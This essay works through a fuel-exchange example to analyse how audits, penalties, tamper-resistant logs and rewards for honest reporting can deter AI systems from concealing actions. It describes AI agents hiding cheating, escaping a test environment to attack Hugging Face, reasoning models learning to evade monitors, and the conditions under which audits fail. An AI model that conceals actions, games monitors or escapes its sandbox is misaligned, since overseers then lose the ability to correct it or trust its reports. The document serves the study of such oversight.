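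Software can also do much of the reading. EU trading firms must already run automated checks on their own orders for signs of manipulation. A similar program could compare the fuel exchange's bulletin with the meter on its tank and alert an official on the first day they differed.

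## Whether a reporting duty would stop well-meant concealment

Most interventions are harder to check than a fuel release that a tank meter records. A supervisor usually examines only a sample of them, and some of the evidence may have gone by the time it looks. In that situation, a system that cares about penalties gains by hiding an action if

G > a × s × P

Here G is the gain from hiding, a is the audit rate (the share of actions the supervisor examines), s is the chance that the evidence survives, and P is the penalty. The reasoning comes from the economics of crime, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also applies to AI.

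Suppose the gain from hiding an action is 10, the penalty is 100 and the supervisor audits one action in five. If every record survives, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20, which is more than the gain. If only 40 per cent survive, it falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8, and the system is better off hiding the action.

| Records that survive | Expected penalty | Penalty that would deter | Audit rate that would deter |
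|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | Above 50 | Above 10% |
| 40% | 8 | Above 125 | Above 25% |
| 5% | 1 | Above 1,000 | None |
| 0% | 0 | None | None |

The last two columns change one thing at a time. If 5 per cent of records remain, the expected penalty is only 5, even when every action is audited.

### When auditing changes the evidence

The table holds the survival of records fixed, but a system that expects an audit may put more effort into concealment. Gans and Holden (2026) model this response in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* and find that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide more thoroughly.

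For example, suppose a system can spend 9 to cut the survival of its records from 100 to 40 per cent, and the penalty is still 100. At an audit rate of 10 per cent, this would reduce its expected penalty by only 6, so it leaves the records alone. At 20 per cent, the reduction is 12, so hiding is worthwhile. A system that gains 15 from the violation now stops, because it would lose whether or not it hid, but one that gains 30 continues and hides. Doubling the audit rate has therefore lowered the supervisor's chance of catching the second system from 10 to 8 per cent.

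Gans and Holden also show when rare audits can deter every kind of agent. The evidence must survive attempts at concealment, the agent must be unable to learn beforehand which actions the supervisor will audit, and the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains, no penalty or audit rate deters every agent. An agent also benefits most from predicting audits when they are rare and the penalties are severe, so a supervisor can't keep cutting the audit rate and raising the penalty to compensate.

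Gans and Holden apply these conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many agents already had their answers by unauthorized means. They kept attacking to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, which would have taken away only their credit for the task, so cheating on an impossible task was never worse than giving up. Hochberg (2026) reports in *Fixed or just hidden?* that some agents tried to disguise what they had done, but that OpenAI found none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs available to its graders. On Gans and Holden's reading, the evidence remained reliable, and the failures were in the size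 of the penalty and in a grader that OpenAI had fixed in advance.

### Limited human review

An audit also needs somebody to read the evidence. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a firm can respond to each sanction by redesigning its conduct, which the regulator then has to detect again. Better monitoring deters the firm only above a certain level of investment. Below that level, the regulator may detect more and work harder without reducing the harm. The level rises if AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm.

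Jin and colleagues add that when people must review what the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as missed violations. Suppose the fuel exchange takes 1,000 routine actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If the monitor also catches one hidden release that day, the supervisor has 11 flags. If its staff can examine only five, picked at random, they have a 45 per cent chance of examining the release. Cutting false alarms to 0.4 per cent would leave five flags, and the staff could examine them all.

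The investigators of the July incident ran into this problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They still had doubts about whether the AI had read the transcripts correctly. Complete logs do not remove the difficulty, because when several agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

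Passi and Singh (2026) studied the oversight of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they warn that an agent that almost always works correctly can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop looking closely. A fuel exchange that had filled every order for two years would probably get little scrutiny, even in a week when scrutiny mattered.

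### When the system means well

The audit condition assumes that the penalty lowers the system's score, which for a benevolent system is the welfare of the people it serves. If the supervisor fines the operator and the score leaves out the operator's money, the fine doesn't affect the score, and concealment gives the system a higher score at any audit rate. The fine can still influence the operator, who can change what the score includes.

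One simulation gives a rough example of an agent with no reason to mind a penalty. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in an experiment and kept committing crimes. It had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. That agent was not benevolent, but a system instructed to fill fuel orders might be just as indifferent to a fine.

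Suspending the system is different, because a benevolent system could count its own suspension as a loss to the public, even if it had no wish to keep running. Suppose the supervisor suspends the exchange's software whenever it learns of a quiet release, and the software counts this as a loss of 100. With intact records and an audit rate of 20 per cent, an honest report brings a certain loss of 100, while hiding brings an average loss of 20. If the suspension lasts twice as long, the advantage of hiding grows from 80 to 160.

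The penalty therefore has to apply to hidden releases and not to honestly reported ones. If the system is suspended only for hiding a release, the same loss of 100 deters concealment, provided the system expects to lose less than 20, by its own measure, from an honest report. That expected loss is G in the audit condition. At the fuel exchange, it includes the orders that would go unfilled if the supervisor overruled the release or the news leaked.

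A system might also welcome correction if it doubts its own judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an agent that can act at once or let a person stop it, and finds that the less certain the agent is about what people want, the more reason it has to preserve the off switch. Suppose a release would do either 10 units of good or 10 of harm, and the supervisor stops every harmful release but also mistakenly stops one good release in 20. A system that is 60 per cent sure the release is good expects 2 units of good from acting alone and 5.7 from reporting first. If it is 99 per cent sure, it expects more from acting alone (9.8) than from reporting (9.4).

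*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that an agent has less to gain from correction as it becomes more competent. This is a problem for anyone relying on humility to keep a system honest. The fuel exchange may forecast demand better than its supervisor and be right to trust its forecasts, but its score omits the hospital's needs, so it has no doubts about those either.

### Paying for honest reports

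Penalties during training can also teach an AI to conceal. Hochberg models an agent that can do a task honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a hidden way or report that the task is impossible. A penalty for detected cheating makes the agent return to honest work on tasks it is confident it can do. On other tasks, it can shift the agent from open to hidden cheating. Suppose cheating and hiding it together use up a tenth of the reward, and an agent that is caught loses only the reward. Reporting that a task is impossible then becomes better than hidden cheating only if the monitor catches more than 90 per cent of hidden cheating. Adding a fine makes hidden cheating even more attractive relative to open cheating.

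Developers could instead reward the agent for admitting that it can't do the task. If the monitor catches half of all hidden cheating, hiding is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the full reward, so an honest report on a task the agent knows to be impossible must earn more than that. Developers would need to check some reports, because otherwise the agent could collect this reward for tasks it could have done. OpenAI says it began a version of this after the July incident, expanding its graders to also reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

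At the fuel exchange, the impossible task might be to fill every order through a long fault without touching the hospital's fuel. The operator should give the system credit for reporting that it can't do this. It should also give credit for any report that matches the meter, including a report of zero releases. If it instead gave credit for each reported release, the system could earn more by making releases nobody needed.

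A penalty low enough to encourage confession may be too low to deter the breach. Suppose a system can gain 10 by exceeding its release limit, and that hiding the breach carries the expected penalty of 8 from the earlier example. The penalty for a reported breach must exceed 10 to deter the breach but be below 8 for the system to report it, so no single penalty can do both. Gans and Holden find that a separate penalty for continuing the violation can solve this, if continuing without leaving evidence is costly enough and the law does not cap the penalty too low.

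Rewarding honest reports still trains the system against whatever the supervisor uses to judge honesty. In one experiment that Hochberg describes, researchers penalized a reasoning model each time a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. *Deviant Machines* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the signals that developers penalize separate from those they monitor. OpenAI similarly leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample.

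Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with one that plays no part in it. The exchange's operator could score the system on the first monitor while the supervisor keeps the second. If mismatches disappeared from the first but continued on the second, the system would have learned to pass the training monitor's checks instead of reporting honestly.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to reward honesty when nobody knows an agent's aims or abilities. In their framework, an agent can conceal an ability but can't fake one it lacks, and under some conditions a designer can use agents' reports about one another to discipline them. In the exchange, a second forecasting program might expose a system that pretended not to have foreseen a shortage, though two programs with the same training could stay silent for the same reasons.

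### Evidence the system does not supply

An independent record affects s in the audit condition, so it works whether or not the system fears a penalty. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor must be able to establish from the records, which is what the system did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the exchange must notify its supervisor within an hour of a release. If the log records the amount of every release but not the time of the notice, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the exchange complied.

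Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they resist tampering. The weakest can be changed without a trace. Stronger ones link each entry mathematically to the one before it, so that altering an entry breaks the chain. The strongest also carry a digital signature that outsiders can verify. In the tests they cite, a program that checked each action before it happened and kept signed, linked records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. It also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions, which would be enough to overwhelm the supervisor's five daily reviews.

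If the system records 5 units of reserve fuel as "pipeline delivery", signing the record only preserves the false entry. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives its lowest grade to an agent's own account of its conduct. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) likewise argues that detection becomes real when it relies on evidence the agent did not supply, and that deterrence fades if agents never see anyone caught. A meter on the fuel tank would provide independent evidence. To check whether a line is missing from a bulletin, the supervisor would need its own copy of the bulletin and the data behind it.

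Measuring outcomes helps only if the measure distinguishes good results from bad ones. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) consider AI agents that choose people's working hours. A government could see the same incomes, and the same response to a tax change, whether the agents were pushing people to work too much or too little, so it would need to know how the agents chose. Similarly, daily fuel sales are 100 units whether the reserve stands at 60 or 10. The tank level and the hospital's supply distinguish the two cases.

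A supervisor can also rely less on the system's honesty. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses a designer who delegates a decision to an AI that may be working for or against the designer. The designer can limit the information the AI receives and fix how many people it treats, since totals are easier to audit than individual choices.

Their example, scaled up to 900 patients, has 400 who would benefit from a treatment and 500 whom it would harm. If the AI has full information and must treat 400, a good AI helps all 400 and a hostile one harms 400. Now suppose the AI's information can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third, and it may treat only 150. A good AI can help all 150, while a hostile one would harm 100 and help 50. Counting patients helped minus patients harmed, a designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8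 values the first arrangement at −100 and the second at +25.

A benevolent system is far less dangerous than Fudenberg and Liang's hostile one, but a cap on the total number of quiet releases works whatever the motive. The exchange's supervisor could impose one without understanding how the system picks the days. The operator could also withhold data on how demand responds to each bulletin. That would make it harder for the system to learn during training that disclosure lowers the score, though a language model might work that out anyway.

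### A layered scheme for the fuel exchange

These remedies can be combined. Suppose the exchange adopts the following scheme before any fault occurs:

1. A public rule allows unannounced releases of up to 5 units a day, as long as the reserve stays at or above 20 units, which belong to the hospital in an emergency.
2. The supervisor receives a sealed notice of each release at once, with the amount and the reason, and its own meter checks the amount.
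3. The exchange publishes the total released in each month, 30 days after the month ends.
4. It publishes the full record of each release after 180 days.

The hospital's emergency plan relied on 60 units. Its fleet manager reads the rule, sees that only 20 are certain and arranges 40 elsewhere, for example in the hospital's own tank. There is a good case for the exchange's customers to pay for this, since they benefit from the quiet releases.

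The same pipeline fault then begins on the first day of a month, leaving supply 5 units a day short. The supervisor learns of it that day and arranges for 3 units a day to arrive by road from day 5.

| When | Release | Reserve at the end of the day | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | None | 60 | Everyone knows the rule and the 20-unit minimum |
| Day 1 | 5 | 55 | The operator and supervisor learn of the fault and the release |
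| Day 4 | 5 | 40 | The supervisor has four notices that match its meter |
| Day 5 | 2 | 38 | The road hauliers know they are carrying extra fuel |
| Day 10 | 2 | 28 | The supervisor has ten notices; drivers and the hospital know only the rule |
| Day 60 | | | The public learns that 32 units left the reserve that month |
| Day 180 | | | The public can read the dates, amounts, reasons and approvals |

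Every buyer has had fuel, as in the original story, but the reserve holds 28 units instead of 10, and the hospital has another 40 of its own. If the pipeline is still out on day thirteen, the reserve falls to 22, and it reaches the minimum at the end of day fourteen. Quiet releases must then stop, but by that point the supervisor has had two weeks to prepare an announcement and a limit on purchases.

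If no road deliveries are available, the reserve would reach 20 at the end of day eight, and the scheme would leave 5 units of orders unfilled on each of the last two days. For a system scored only on filled orders, this is a loss of 10. But the public rule already settles the hospital's share, so hiding a release from the supervisor would recover those units only if the system was also willing to break the rule and able to get past the meter.

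### Leaks, a captured supervisor and guesses from the totals

If the news leaked on day 1, demand would jump to 130, and about 290 units of orders would go unfilled over the ten days, even with the road deliveries. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it that day. With five such people, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent and the expected loss is 14 units. With 50, the chance is about 39 per cent and the expected loss is 115 units.

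A larger circle gives the system more reason to conceal a problem from the supervisor, because concealment avoids the expected loss from a leak. With a daily meter check and intact records, a penalty would outweigh that motive if it were worth more than 14 units to the system in the small circle, or more than 115 in the large one. The penalty could be the loss of its power to make quiet releases, which would matter to a system that cares about filled orders. The hauliers could leak the news, but they need not know why they are carrying extra fuel. The supervisor should also have a purchase limit ready to announce if the news gets out.

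A captured supervisor, one that sides with the operator, could file the notices and do nothing. Sending a second sealed copy to a national auditor would help, because the auditor could compare the two sets later. *Who Audits Whom* also recommends that a named person, never an AI system, sign an audit. An official whose name will appear in the published record has a reason to read the notices. Neither the operator nor the supervisor should be able to move the publication date. The Bank of England's 2008 loans lacked this safeguard. Even with these measures, a captured supervisor could ignore a bad release for 180 days, so the hospital's 20 units would be safer in a tank that the exchange's software cannot open.

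Publishing the totals too soon could reveal the secret. A weekly total at the end of day seven would show that 26 units had left a reserve the exchange rarely touches. Drivers would start hoarding, and the 14 units left above the minimum would cover less than half a day of the extra demand. With a monthly total and a 30-day wait, no figure would appear until at least 30 days after a release. By then, this fault would have ended or the reserve would have reached its minimum.

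Drivers who read on day 60 about the 32 units might reasonably expect another fault. Suppose their estimate of the chance of a shortage on any given day rose from 10 to 30 per cent. They would still buy as usual, given the earlier assumption that they hoard only when a shortage is more likely than not. In a region with frequent faults, their estimate could rise above 50 per cent, and the exchange would then have to choose between a longer wait and a larger reserve. The exchange would also have to publish a total every month, even when it was zero, so that drivers could not infer anything from a missing figure.
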